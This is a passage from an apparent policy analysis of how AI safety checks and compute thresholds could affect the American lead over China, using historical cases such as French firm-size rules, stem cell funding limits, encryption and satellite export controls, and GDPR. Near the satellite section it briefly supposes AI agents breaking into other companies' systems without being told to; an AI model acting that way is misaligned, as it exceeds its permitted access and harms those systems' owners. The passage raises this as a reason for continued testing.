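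The company one step behind, however, does less research, because the leader's patent will probably expire soon and let it copy for free. Its rate of innovation falls from 0.22 to 0.12 a year, but it still catches up far more often than before, at a rate of 0.83 a year including expired patents. If distillation affects Chinese developers in the same way, stopping it would slow them at first but give them more reason to develop their own methods. In the catch-up equation, *c* would fall and *h* might rise.

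In a simpler version of the model, where the maximum lead is two steps, the government takes away part of the reward for being far ahead by raising the rate at which two-step leaders lose their patents. Although the rule applies only to those leaders, other companies also do less research. Raising that rate by 0.1 a year lowers the innovation rate by 0.2 for one-step leaders, level companies and one-step followers, and by 0.4 for companies two steps behind.

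A check on whoever leads the AI race could discourage a follower that expects to face the check if it takes the lead. Suppose taking the lead is worth $10 billion to a developer, the check costs the leader $2 billion, and developers do research in proportion to the reward. A domestic follower then has $8 billion to gain and does 20% less research. A foreign follower outside the law's reach still has $10 billion to gain, and might have more because the check would make its strongest rival less able to retake the lead. If that were worth another $1 billion, the foreign follower would do 10% more research than before.

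Such a check would protect the leader from challengers at home but would not discourage challengers abroad. This difference disappears if foreign developers must follow the same rule, as a foreign company must when it is the first to submit a new kind of medical device to the FDA.

The effort on both sides also depends on the conditions for lifting a check. If the United States slowed down but sped up again when China came close to dominance, as AI Futures Project suggested, American companies would have less reason to build a long lead, because the government might make them use it up by slowing down. But China would also gain less from getting close if its leaders believed that the United States would speed up.

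Evidence of such effects in the technology industry is scarce. Acemoglu and Akcigit point to the US government's antitrust case against Microsoft, which began in 1998. Relative to the industry average, Microsoft's research spending had been rising since the mid-1980s and appeared to decline after the case. The relative spending of ten other large technology companies, including Oracle and Adobe, also appeared to decline, even though a weaker Microsoft should have helped them. Perhaps they saw less to gain from becoming as dominant as Microsoft. But smaller companies may instead have raised the average by spending more, and the dot-com boom was changing the whole industry at the time.

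### French companies with 49 employees

There is much more evidence on what companies do when a rule applies only above a certain size. In France, a company that reached 50 employees had to set up a health and safety committee, a profit-sharing plan and a works council with its own budget, among other duties. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) used tax records from 1995 to 2007 to study how companies reacted.

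The number of companies normally falls smoothly as size increases, but France had unusually many companies with just under 50 employees and unusually few with 50 or more. Of the companies with 49 employees, 12% still had 49 a year later, while 4% of those with 47 and 2% of those with 52 stayed the same size. Companies just below the threshold were also more productive than their size would suggest, so some would probably have grown without it. Garicano and colleagues estimated that the duties that begin at 50 employees cost companies as much as a 2.3% tax on labor would. Smaller companies gained because they paid lower wages and avoided the duties.

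*The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) examined whether the same threshold reduced innovation, using patents matched to 182,347 companies that had between 10 and 100 employees when they entered the data. The share of companies with a patent rose with company size, but it dipped just below 50 employees and rose more slowly after that.

Companies near the threshold might have differed from others in other ways, so Aghion and colleagues also looked at what happened when foreign demand for a company's exports grew. Exporting manufacturers generally patented more in response, but the increase was much smaller among those with 45 to 49 employees, as one would expect if they were avoiding growth.

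Aghion and colleagues then used an economic model to estimate that the rules reduced innovation across the whole country by 5.7%, enough to lower annual growth from about 1.7% to 1.6%. Most of the loss came from companies innovating less, and little from there being fewer large companies. The estimate is imprecise. Losses range from roughly 1% to 10% across the middle half of the plausible values for the cost of the rules, and the calculation extends results from companies near the threshold to much larger ones.

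The lost innovations were mostly minor. Among the most-cited 10% of patents, the dip below 50 employees was barely visible. A small improvement that pushes a company just over the threshold may not be worth the extra duties, but a major one is. The threshold also shifted innovation toward automation, which lets a company expand without hiring.

*Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees* (Askenazy, Breda and colleagues, 2022) raised a serious objection to both studies. The tax records contain the number of employees that each company declares. When Askenazy and colleagues counted employees from payroll records instead, the spike at 49 disappeared. The share of companies that under-reported their size rose from about 50% to 70% at the threshold. Under-reporting also helped companies avoid their duties. The share with a works council rose from around 25% to 60% once a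 company's declared size passed 49. *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, a related working paper by Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), found that companies faced practically no penalty for a false figure and that the threshold may have had only limited effects on their growth.

Garicano and colleagues had also tried payroll data and got similar costs, because their estimate depends mainly on the shortage of companies at all sizes above 50. But if many companies above the threshold were ignoring the rules, both studies probably overestimated what the rules cost. False reporting explains the dip in innovation less well. If larger companies falsely reported 49 employees, their patents would be counted at that size, which should raise the share of innovative companies there. The dip could still be an illusion if the companies that lied innovated unusually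 little, but more likely some companies really did hold back on innovation.

### AI developers near a threshold

Clear cases of an AI developer deliberately staying below a regulatory threshold are hard to find. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models were below California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but Anthropic recommended a lower threshold, which a company trying to avoid the rules would hardly do. A cluster of models just under 10²⁶ would be better evidence, but outsiders can't reliably check for one while laboratories keep their training compute secret.

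The present laws give growing companies little reason to stay small. A developer with $490 million in revenue that is growing by 50% a year would give up $245 million in revenue by not growing for a year. Growing would be far better even if it had to pay the full $25 million that Scott Alexander estimated for tests. Few French companies with 49 employees had such good prospects for growth.

A compute threshold is easier to avoid. A developer that planned to use 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations can stay under the threshold by using 10% fewer, and lose little capability. One that planned to use three times the threshold would have to give up two thirds of its training compute, which probably wouldn't be worth it to avoid paperwork. As in France, the threshold should therefore mainly discourage developers from going slightly over it. It might also push them to train more efficiently, much as the French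 rules pushed companies to automate. That could make models more capable for the same amount of compute, and the methods could spread to followers.

Heavier checks would give companies more reason to avoid them. California's proposed SB 27 would impose a cap and a waiting period on companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on frontier research. A company spending $1.05 billion could escape both by cutting that budget by just under 5%, whereas a strict cap might slow its research by half. The leaders spend too much to do this, so the American companies just behind them are the most likely to hold back. Chinese developers outside the law's reach would have no such reason to stay small.

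Developers might also do what the French companies did and report a convenient number. Training compute is at least as hard to check from outside as the size of a company's workforce, especially when a developer builds a model in several stages or trains it on the outputs of another model. If regulators rely on developers' own figures, a cluster of models just below a threshold could mean that companies are doing less research, or only that they are counting compute differently.

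## Limits on research and foreign sales: stem cells, encryption and satellites

The United States has several times restricted its own researchers or companies in a field it led, while foreign competitors remained free to respond. In the 1990s it limited foreign sales of strong encryption. In 1999 it tightened export rules for commercial satellites, and in 2001 it limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells.

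### The 2001 limit on stem cell funding

Embryonic stem cells can turn into any type of cell in the body, so researchers hoped to use them to study diseases and replace damaged tissue. James Thomson's laboratory at the University of Wisconsin first isolated them from human embryos in 1998. The method destroyed the embryos, which many Americans opposed. In August 2001, President George W. Bush allowed federal funding for research on existing cell lines (populations of cells that keep dividing in the laboratory), but not for creating or studying new ones. States, companies and private donors could still fund any of this research.

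The previous administration had invited applications for federal grants but awarded none, so the policy was not simply a cut. But scientists had expected looser conditions, and contamination with mouse cells made most of the approved lines unsuitable for treating patients. Scientists with federal funding also had to use a separate laboratory for any work on newer lines.

In *Growing Stem Cells* (2012), Furman, Murray and Stern estimated how much research the United States lost. They took 16 important early papers on human embryonic stem cells and counted how many later papers cited them each year, in the United States and elsewhere. Other countries were gaining ground in many sciences, so a falling American share alone wouldn't have shown that the policy was to blame. The researchers therefore made the same comparison for 51 papers on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. That field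 also grew out of an American breakthrough in 1998, but it faced no new restriction. They counted any American shortfall in stem cells beyond the trend in RNA interference as an effect of the policy.

By this measure, American follow-on research was 59% below the expected level in 2002 and 2003, and 29% below it from 2004 to 2007. The shortfall for the whole period was 35–40%. The worst year was 2003, when the United States produced 40% of the expected amount. By 2007 the gap was no longer statistically significant.

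The estimate for 2001 is harder to explain. American research was already 51% below the expected level that year, although Bush announced the policy only in August and papers in this field take about six months to a year to appear. Furman and colleagues suggest that uncertainty after the 2000 election discouraged researchers. Even that leaves little time for an effect on papers published in 2001, so some of the early shortfall may have had other causes.

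The recovery came mainly from researchers who could find other money or other partners. At the 25 leading American universities, output fell in 2002 and 2003, then recovered almost completely, while other American institutions recovered only in part. Harvard set up a stem cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. Papers by Americans working with foreign colleagues fell behind only in 2001, while papers by Americans alone fell behind much more. State governments later contributed, but little of their money had arrived when the recovery began.

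### Whether other countries pulled ahead

Early observers worried that the United States was falling behind in human embryonic stem cell research. Owen-Smith and McCormick's *An international gap in human ES cell research* (2006) found 132 papers published between November 1998 and the end of 2004 that used or created the cells. After 2002, laboratories outside the United States published significantly more of these papers than American laboratories, and the gap was growing.

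But the rest of the world combined publishes more than the United States in most sciences, so such a gap isn't necessarily due to policy. The American papers also appeared in more influential journals, with an average impact factor (a measure of how often other papers cite a journal) of 15.8, compared with 8.7 for foreign papers. Foreign laboratories still relied on American materials, since two thirds of all the papers used cell lines from Wisconsin. Those lines remained available after 2001, so the American restriction did not cut off the most important spillover.

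*Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015) used several more years of data and found no significant overall loss. It compared each group of countries' share of 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells with that group's share of papers in two related fields.

| Field | United States | Countries with flexible rules | Countries with tight rules |
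|---|---|---|---|
| Human embryonic stem cells, 1999–2010 | 34% | 54% | 11% |
| Other stem cells, 1999–2010 | 29% | 43% | 28% |
| RNA interference, 1998–2010 | 34% | 37% | 25% |

This is compatible with a large early shortfall. Researchers published only 42 papers on human embryonic stem cells in the first five years, so most of the total comes from later years, after American research had recovered. The two studies also counted different things, because a paper can cite Thomson's work without using embryonic stem cells.

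Countries with tight rules, such as Germany, France and Japan, lost much more share than the United States. They produced 11% of the papers on human embryonic stem cells but at least 25% of those in each related field. These countries typically banned the research itself, while the United States only withheld federal money. Countries with flexible rules gained share, and scientists in China, India and Brazil told one researcher that American reluctance had given them an opportunity. Vakili and colleagues suggest that the American policy may have served as a signal to invest.

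The American advantage later weakened. *The race is on* found that American publication slowed relative to foreign publication between 2008 and 2010 and fell in the final year. This decline is weak evidence about the limit, because President Obama had lifted it in March 2009 and researchers could by then make similar cells from ordinary adult tissue.

A restriction on public funding would matter much less for AI than it did for stem cells, because private companies pay for frontier development. A legal cap on research compute would also apply to privately funded work, so American developers couldn't avoid it by using private money, as Harvard did. In that respect, the cap would be more like the German or Japanese rules. The speed of recovery also matters, because American stem cell research took about six years to return to roughly its expected level, and the current American lead in AI is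 a matter of months.

### Encryption and the 40-bit limit

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until 1996, US law treated most encryption products as munitions, and companies needed an individual license to export them. In 1992 the government agreed to approve some products quickly if their keys were no longer than 40 bits. According to *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2005), a personal computer of the time could break a message encrypted with a 40-bit key in about a month. Each extra bit doubles the work, so breaking the 56-bit American standard took about 65,000 times as long.

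The limits were meant to protect American intelligence agencies' ability to read foreign communications, but they also weakened security at home. American computer companies typically made more than half their sales abroad. A separate, stronger version for domestic customers would have cost more and shown foreign customers that theirs was worse, so many companies sold Americans the weaker version too.

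Foreign companies had no such limit. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than a survey had found in December 1997. At least 167 used strong encryption, and the average quality was comparable to that of American products. Some foreign companies advertised that buying from an American supplier meant red tape and possibly weak encryption. Foreign companies could also sell strong encryption in the United States, where the Finnish company Data Fellows had NASA and the US Air Force as customers.

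The survey's most striking example was Brokat, a German company founded in 1994. It offered stronger encryption than German banks could get in American web browsers, and it won half the European market for internet banking software. Encryption brought in no more than 10% of its revenue, because banks that came for security also bought its other products. But Brokat became insolvent in 2001, during the dot-com crash, so its early advantage from American regulation didn't last.

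The number of foreign products is a poor measure of how much business American companies lost. A survey lists a product regardless of how many customers it has, and Hoffman and colleagues were specifically looking for new foreign products. Americans for Computer Privacy, which took part in the industry's talks with the government on encryption policy, helped pay for their 1999 survey. The 1997 survey had found 963 American products and 656 foreign ones. A government study in 1996 concluded that American companies still dominated world software markets, although customers sometimes chose foreign products because they couldn't judge how strong the encryption was.

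In the 1999 fiscal year, the government processed 1,749 applications to export encryption and denied only 20, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2000 Foreign Policy Report* (2000). Denials don't capture the full effect of the limits, because companies had already designed their products to satisfy the rules or decided not to apply. Customers who needed a system quickly could also buy elsewhere instead of waiting for a license.

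### Why the encryption limits ended

The government lifted most of the limits in steps. It freed 56-bit products for export in 1998, but customers by then expected 128 bits. From January 2000, companies could sell encryption of any strength to most private customers abroad after a technical review, which normally took 30 days. Later that year the government dropped the 30-day wait for exports to the European Union and eight other countries, matching a change in European rules, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001). License applications fell by 37% in the 2000 fiscal year.

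Foreign competition was one reason for the change, but Diffie and Landau say the main one was the internet, which created a large demand for secure communication. Open-source software made the limits harder to enforce, because foreign programmers could add encryption to an American program themselves. A court case might have established that publishing encryption code was protected speech. The military wanted to buy ordinary commercial software, which would be secure enough only if companies had a reason to put strong encryption in it. Vice President Al Gore, who announced the change, also needed Silicon Valley's support for his presidential campaign.

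Congress added to the pressure to relax limits on encryption exports. Five House committees approved a bill to do so in 1999, but the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* reports that it went no further. The administration made similar changes by regulation, which let it keep control of the policy.

For most of this period, the government refused to base the limits on what foreigners could already buy elsewhere. American export law allowed for such a test, known as foreign availability, but a 1996 presidential order suspended it for encryption. According to the order, exports could harm national security even where comparable foreign products existed, and arguing over the evidence in public could reveal classified information.

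That position made some sense, because the limits could help intelligence agencies by delaying widespread encryption, even if they didn't keep it from any particular adversary. A foreign government that wanted strong encryption could probably get it, but most people used whatever came with their computers. If few messages were encrypted, the agencies could read the rest and pay special attention to the few that were.

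### Satellites return to the munitions list

In 1996, a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite crashed. Engineers from two American companies, Loral and Hughes, helped investigate the failure without the required license, and the Defense Department concluded that they had very likely led China to the cause. The Commerce Department had controlled commercial communications satellites under looser rules since 1996. Congress responded to the incident by moving them back to the State Department's munitions list, under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), effective March 1999.

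American companies now needed permission for many routine parts of a sale, including discussing technical details with a customer or an insurer. The rules covered sales to allies as well as to China, and they also applied to universities. The Los Angeles Times (2000) reported that Stanford abandoned plans to launch a student-built satellite on a Russian rocket because the university would have had to register as an arms exporter.

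The American share of the market then fell. Via Satellite's *Experts See Export Controls Harming U.S. Sales* (2006) reported a fall from 83% to 50%, citing figures from the Washington think tank CSIS. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007), a government study based partly on a compulsory survey of the industry, found smaller declines.

| American share of | Before the change | 1999–2001 | 2002–2006 |
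|---|---|---|---|
| All commercial communications satellites launched | 84% (1994–1998) | 79% | 65% |
| Commercial communications satellites in geostationary orbit | 72% (1994–1998) | 66% | 62% |
| World revenue from making satellites | 63% (1996–1998) | 52% | 42% |

The first row overstates how much competitiveness American companies lost. In the late 1990s they built large fleets of small satellites for telephone networks such as Iridium and Globalstar, and the American share was bound to fall once these were finished. The second row excludes those fleets and shows a decline of 10 points instead of 19. Some of that smaller decline came too early for the new rules to have caused it, because a satellite usually launches years after a customer orders it.

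### European satellites without American parts

Foreign competitors used the American rules as a selling point. In the early 2000s, the French company Alcatel announced a satellite that contained no parts subject to ITAR, so customers could buy it and choose a rocket without US government approval. Alcatel's market share rose from about 10% in 1998 to more than 20% in 2004. According to The Space Review's *The effects of export control on the space industry*, no Chinese operator had bought a satellite subject to American export rules since the change, and European and Israeli companies had won more than six Chinese orders. An American executive complained in Via Satellite's *ITAR* (2008) that foreign manufacturers could also use China's inexpensive Long March rockets.

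Parts suppliers lost business too. European companies redesigned a star tracker, which a satellite uses to find its orientation, to replace American components with French ones. Some American companies said the European Space Agency had told manufacturers to find suppliers outside the United States and had paid to develop competing products. Customers have little reason to return to an American supplier once a good alternative exists, so these losses may outlast the rule that caused them.

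As with encryption, delay seems to have cost more than refusals. The State Department denied fewer than 1% of ITAR applications from 2003 to 2006, but companies told the Air Force Research Laboratory that ITAR had cost them $2.35 billion in foreign sales, mainly because licenses took so long to get. Complying with export controls cost the industry about $49 million a year. If the lost sales all fell within those four years, they were about 12 times the compliance costs, and without the losses foreign sales would have been roughly 17% higher. These estimates come from the companies, which wanted looser rules.

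The effect of the export rules is difficult to separate from other causes. World revenue from making satellites fell from $11.8 billion in 1998 to less than $10 billion in 1999, and a slump in telecommunications later reduced orders. A slump alone doesn't explain why the American share fell, but it could have hurt American companies more than their foreign competitors if the American companies depended more on the telephone networks. Via Satellite (2000) acknowledged that nobody could say exactly how much of the decline was due to stricter controls.

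Foreign governments also favored their own industries. The French state owned part of Alcatel, and when American companies added their own explanations to the government survey, they most often listed a preference for European products. Export licensing was a factor in 63% of the product categories where they faced foreign competition, and cost in 37%. Via Satellite (2008) also blamed outsourcing. The export rules probably gave European governments and companies a stronger reason to do what they already wanted to do. Congress eventually allowed most commercial satellites to return to Commerce Department control, which happened in 2014, fifteen years after the move.

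### Why a check at home is different

Unlike a domestic safety check, export limits close foreign markets to the leading country's companies. An American developer whose model passes a required test can sell it in Europe or India as freely as in California. An export limit may bar the developer from selling there however safe the model is, and the followers get those customers and the revenue from them.

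The leader can still lose some customers while they wait for a domestic test to finish. Losing a satellite sale because of a late license was expensive, since the customer chose one supplier and kept the satellite for many years. Most businesses can switch AI models much more easily, although those that have built products around one model may be reluctant to.

A domestic safety test could deter foreign customers, as ITAR did, if its outcome or timing were uncertain. Foreign satellite customers avoided American parts because Washington might delay or forbid a later step, even though it rarely refused. The June 2026 directive that took Anthropic's models offline raised a similar concern in Europe, but it was an export control, not a safety test. A published test with a fixed deadline should cause less concern than case-by-case approval.

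### Satellite images before 2020

American companies also need a license from NOAA, the US weather and oceans agency, to operate private satellites that take images of the Earth. For years, NOAA limited the detail of images that companies could sell to anyone except the US government. These limits applied to customers at home as well as abroad, so they were closer to an AI release check than the satellite export rules were.

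The limits made sense while only a few governments had good images, but by the end of the 1990s foreign operators were selling them too, as CSIS pointed out in a study of satellite technology. In the most famous case, Congress tried to anticipate this with a 1996 law that barred American companies from selling images of Israel more detailed than those available from foreign companies. Regulators set the limit at two meters of ground per pixel. Foreign companies had been selling much sharper images for years by the time regulators lowered it to 40 centimeters in 2020. Tying the limit to foreign availability therefore didn't help American companies until regulators updated it.

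The problem was worse in radar imaging, which works at night and through clouds. In 1998, the government licensed the American company RDL to build a radar satellite with a resolution of one meter, but would let it sell only coarser images to most customers. The satellite never flew. In 2007, Germany launched TerraSAR-X, which also had a resolution of one meter, and sold its images commercially. Italy and Canada sold radar images as well. The American radar company Capella Space got its first satellite into orbit only in December 2018, almost a year after ICEYE, a Finnish start-up.

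Licensing was only one of the reasons for this. European and Canadian governments paid much of the cost of their countries' radar satellites, while the American military had its own satellites and less need to buy commercial images. But American investors also had to consider that the government might forbid a company to sell its best product.

### The three tiers

In 2020, NOAA adopted a rule that bases the conditions of a license on whether customers can already get similar images elsewhere.

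| Tier | Who else offers substantially the same images | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sources that NOAA doesn't license, such as foreign companies | The minimum required by law |
| 2 | Only other American license holders | The government can also order temporary limits, for example in a crisis |
| 3 | Nobody | As in tier 2, plus special temporary conditions, normally for one year and for at most three |

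A system moves to a lower tier when similar images become available. If a Finnish company starts selling images as good as those from an American company in tier 3, the American company should move to tier 1. If the competitor is also American, both companies belong in tier 2, because the US government can still keep the images off the market by restricting both. The time limit in tier 3 also protects a company whose rivals never catch up.

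Under the 2006 national space policy, officials were already supposed to look favorably on exports of space products that were available, or soon would be, on the world market. They were to reserve the strictest treatment for technology significantly better than anything foreigners had or would soon have. The 2020 rule applied a similar principle through tiers with time limits.

In August 2023, NOAA removed 39 temporary conditions from American licenses, including worldwide restrictions on radar images. Umbra, an American radar company, then began offering images with a resolution of 16 centimeters, much sharper than those of TerraSAR-X in 2007. This made American companies competitive on quality, but ICEYE had launched more than 40 satellites by early 2025, far more than Capella or Umbra.

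It is hard to know how much of this was due to the rule. Capella and Umbra both started before 2020. Small satellites and launches had become cheaper, and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 increased demand for radar images. But removing the conditions directly affected what Umbra could sell.

### A check that lapses when followers draw level

The same principle could apply to a dangerous AI ability, such as finding and exploiting unknown software flaws. While only one American developer had a model with this ability, the government could restrict the model's release. Once another American developer had one, some restrictions would remain for both. If a Chinese developer then published the weights of a comparable model, the restrictions on the American companies would end.

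Such a rule would limit how long a release check could delay a model. With a lag of 93 days, a 30-day test would run its full length, but a six-month restriction would end about halfway through. The American developer could then release its model immediately, because the model would already be built. The developer would lose sales during the restriction, but a follower wouldn't have the market to itself unless regulators were slow to notice that the follower had caught up. In the case of Israel, they took years. AI rules would need a much faster process, perhaps one that let developers submit evidence and lifted the restriction automatically if regulators didn't respond within two weeks.

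The principle works less well for checks that slow research. In the earlier example, a test that slowed American progress by a fifth used up a 93-day lead in about 15 months. Lifting the check at that point would stop China from pulling ahead, but it wouldn't restore the lead. If the check returned whenever an American company got ahead again, the two countries might stay roughly level. A government that wanted to keep half of the lead would have to lift the check after seven or eight months, when the lead had fallen to about 46 days.

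It would also have to decide which foreign models count. The satellite rule counts only images that customers can get. Under the same test, a Chinese model that developers used only internally would not lift the American restrictions, even if it mattered most in the race. Beijing could keep American companies restricted by telling Chinese developers not to publish their best models. But this would reduce China's influence among the many businesses that use open-weight models. It would also stop American developers from learning from the unpublished models.

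Deciding whether two AI models are comparable is harder than comparing satellite images, because image resolution is easy to measure, even though it isn't the only thing that matters. Kimi K3.1 Pro slightly outscored Claude Fable 5.2 on one programming test but scored less than half as high on a harder one. A rule based on an overall index could lift restrictions on long, autonomous hacking because a Chinese model was good at short programming tasks. Testing each dangerous ability separately would avoid this, but would require more work and regular revision as models improved.

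Distillation also complicates this, because a follower may catch up by copying the model that the check covers. A leader that wanted its restrictions to end would then have less reason to prevent copying. The government could let the restrictions lapse only for companies with good security, or it could exclude models that had clearly been distilled from American ones when deciding whether others had caught up. But excluding those models would leave American companies restricted after the ability had become available to everyone, which the satellite rule was meant to avoid.

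Whether a check is still useful once other countries catch up depends mostly on what it is supposed to prevent. A limit on satellite images keeps information from an adversary, so it achieves little once the adversary can buy the same images elsewhere. The same is largely true of limits on who may ask an AI model for help with hacking, though the encryption case suggests that even these could still delay widespread use. Checks meant to prevent accidents would still be needed. If an American company's agents might break into other companies' systems without being told to, a Chinese model with the same fault increases the danger, so tests for this behavior would have to continue, whatever the effect on the American lead.

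## Whether firms, money and researchers move away

If a country makes frontier development slow or expensive, developers might move the work elsewhere. The country would then lose companies and skilled people, and the risky work would continue under weaker rules. Economists have studied this possibility for decades in polluting industries and more recently among European technology start-ups.

### Pollution havens

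The pollution haven hypothesis predicts that strict environmental rules push dirty production toward places with weak ones. Having to install filters raises a steel mill's costs, so the mill may lose customers to foreign competitors, and its owners may build their next plant abroad.

*The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness* (Dechezleprêtre and Sato, 2017) reviews the studies that test this. It finds mostly small effects, concentrated in a few energy-intensive industries. The table shows some of the results it reports.

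| Outcome | What changed | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Trade | US spending on pollution control rose by 1% | Net imports rose by 0.4% from Mexico and 0.6% from Canada |
| Trade | The energy price gap between two countries widened by 10% | Imports between them rose by 0.2% |
| Foreign investment | Relative pollution-control costs in a US state rose by 10% | Foreign investment in its manufacturing fell by 0.8% |
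| Plant location | A county in New York State came under strict air-quality rules | Nearly 63% fewer relocating plants arrived |
| Jobs | Some US counties came under strict air-quality rules in the 1970s | They lost about 590,000 jobs, or 3.4% of US manufacturing employment |

Transport costs, closeness to customers, the quality of local workers and the money already sunk in existing plants mattered more. Differences in energy prices, for example, explained only 0.01% of the variation in trade between countries.

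The New York result is much larger than the others, probably because a plant that moves to the next county keeps its customers and much the same workforce. One study of American states found no systematic effect on where companies built new plants. Some of the 590,000 lost jobs probably moved to more lenient counties, so the national loss was smaller.

Environmental rules may also have had small effects because they were cheap to follow. In 2005, the average American factory spent 0.4% of its turnover on compliance, and paper mills, steelworks and oil refineries spent about 1%. People at AI companies gave Scott Alexander a similar figure for testing and disclosure duties, about 1% of training costs. The pollution studies therefore suggest that such duties wouldn't drive developers abroad. They are a much poorer guide to the effects of a strict cap on research compute, which would cost a developer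 far more.

Averages also hide what happens in "footloose" industries, which can move easily. AI companies are footloose in one respect, since they can copy a model to another continent in hours. But they need enormous data centers to build the next model, which makes them harder to move, like steelmakers.

### The Porter hypothesis

In 1995, the business scholars Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde took the opposite view, arguing that strict environmental rules can make companies look for waste they had overlooked, and that the savings may exceed the cost of complying. A country that regulates early may also give its companies a head start in technology that foreign companies will need later.

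Economists distinguish a weak version of this hypothesis, in which regulation leads to innovation, from a strong one, in which the innovation more than pays for the regulation. Dechezleprêtre and Sato found good support for the weak version. The European Union's carbon market, for instance, increased low-carbon innovation at regulated companies by 30%. In some industries, though, cleaner inventions replaced other inventions, so total innovation didn't rise.

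The strong version, that regulation pays for itself, has little support. Studies that followed the whole chain from regulation to innovation to profit found that the gains offset only part of the cost. But some of the costs fade quickly. In the largest American study, productivity at polluting plants under strict rules fell by 4.8%, almost all of it in the first year. The OECD's *The European Union Emissions Trading System and its economic and environmental impacts* found that the carbon market cut emissions by 10% between 2005 and 2012, and that its economic effects were either insignificant or positive.

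As of 2017, nobody had tested whether early regulation gives companies a lasting head start. Thomas made a similar argument about strict drug approval in Britain, but the evidence was suggestive at best.

For AI, the weak version would be that compulsory tests lead to better testing and monitoring methods, which seems likely. Parrack's suggestion that pacing might prevent enough setbacks to avoid slowing development overall is closer to the strong version. It could still be right, since a runaway AI agent can halt a company's work in a way that factory pollution can't, but the evidence from environmental regulation is a reason not to count on it.

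### European start-ups after 2018

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. It limits how companies may use personal data, with fines of up to 4% of worldwide revenue. Data is easier to move than a steel mill, so the law is a useful test of whether digital businesses are more sensitive to regulation than heavy industry is.

*Data Regulation and Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) compared investment in European and American start-ups from 2014 to 2019. After the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect, the number of monthly deals in Europe fell by 26.1% relative to the United States. A comparison with other countries, including Canada, Israel and Japan, also showed a large fall. The effect was strongest in the first six months, and some of it lasted into 2019. *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation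 on Technology Venture Investment*, the full study by the same economists, found that the law's passage two years earlier had a much smaller effect.

Foreign investors pulled back the most. Their deals in the EU fell by 22.2% relative to the American trend, compared with 12.1% for investors from the start-up's own country. Local investors may have had a better idea of how regulators would enforce the law, or fewer attractive alternatives.

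The 26% figure is still cited, often without its limits. *GDPR Reduced EU VC Investment in Technology 26 Percent* (2025), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, presents it as the fall in venture capital investment since the law was enacted. But the original figure counts deals, not money, and its data end in 2019. It also measures the gap between Europe and the United States. If an investor chose an American start-up over a European one because of the law, the gap widened by two deals, although Europe lost only one.

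Later work found a narrower effect. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025) estimated that European deals led by American investors fell by 20.6% and the money in them by 13.2%. The declines for European investors were smaller and not statistically significant. NBER's summary of this research, *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025), estimates the loss of American investment at about $1.6 billion a year and reports that the pullback weakened over time.

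A revised version of the study, by Jin, Leccese and colleagues, also compares industries that depend heavily on data with those that don't. This removes the effect of anything that affected all European start-ups equally, such as a general slowdown. In the data-heavy industries, funding rounds with American investors but no European ones fell by 19.2%. A round drops out of this count if a European investor joins it, so the figure doesn't mean that funding fell by 19.2%. The earlier version had found that American and European investors teamed up more often after the law.

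The GDPR therefore seems to have discouraged foreign investment for at least a year and a half, but these studies don't show European start-ups moving away. Jia and colleagues mention relocation only as a long-run possibility. Moving wouldn't have helped much, since the law covers any company that serves people in the EU. Foreign companies can also gain business without anyone relocating. Silicon Continent's *Is GDPR undermining innovation* reports that Facebook and Google increased their market shares, and cites a study that found the law drove out about a third of available apps.

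The United States is less exposed to this kind of loss than Europe was, because it has more venture capital of its own. The GDPR hurt young companies most, whereas California's AI law exempts them from most of its requirements.

### When moving would pay

An AI developer gains from moving only if the move takes it out of the law's reach. A rule on release normally applies to any company that sells in the jurisdiction, so one that moved to Singapore would still have to comply to sell in California. A rule on research could be easier to escape, especially if it covered only computers inside the country. Legislators can prevent this by counting a developer's compute worldwide, but the rule is harder to enforce if the company has no other business in the country.

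Moving also takes time. Suppose building new data centers, transferring staff and renegotiating contracts would set a developer back six months. If a check slows the developer by a fraction *f*, the move makes up for the lost time after 6/*f* months. That is 30 months for a test that slows progress by a fifth, and 12 months for a cap that halves research speed. A 14-day waiting period, which Lifland expects to cause a total delay of about four weeks, would never justify the move. The developer would also have to trust its new host country not to adopt similar rules in the meantime.

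### Data centers and chips

Developers already put their data centers far from their offices, mostly for reasons unrelated to AI safety law. Large data centers need land, a lot of electricity and a quick grid connection. OpenAI is based in San Francisco, but its best-known data center is in Abilene, Texas, and the five American sites it announced with its partners in September 2025 were all outside California.

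Some of the new capacity is abroad. In May 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced a one-gigawatt data center in Abu Dhabi, where energy and investment money are plentiful. This shows that frontier companies are willing to put large amounts of compute in other countries, so they could avoid a strict American cap on compute that did not cover foreign data centers.

Local opposition can also affect where companies build data centers. Bennett (2026), in *New York's AI data center pause sparks warnings US could lose ground*, reported that Energy Secretary Chris Wright called New York's pause on building AI data centers "backwards", while Senator John Fetterman warned that "China wins". But a company that can't build in New York is much more likely to build in another state than in China. The pause would help China mainly if it reduced how much American companies built in total, or delayed their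 construction long enough to matter.

An American developer would find it very hard to move its compute to China. The best AI chips need an export license to go there, and American rules also cover Chinese-owned companies in other countries. Moving compute to most friendly countries would be easier, although a project in Abu Dhabi needed American approval for its chips. Developers also rent much of their compute under long contracts, and Anthropic's very large agreements tie it to its suppliers.

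### Researchers and investors

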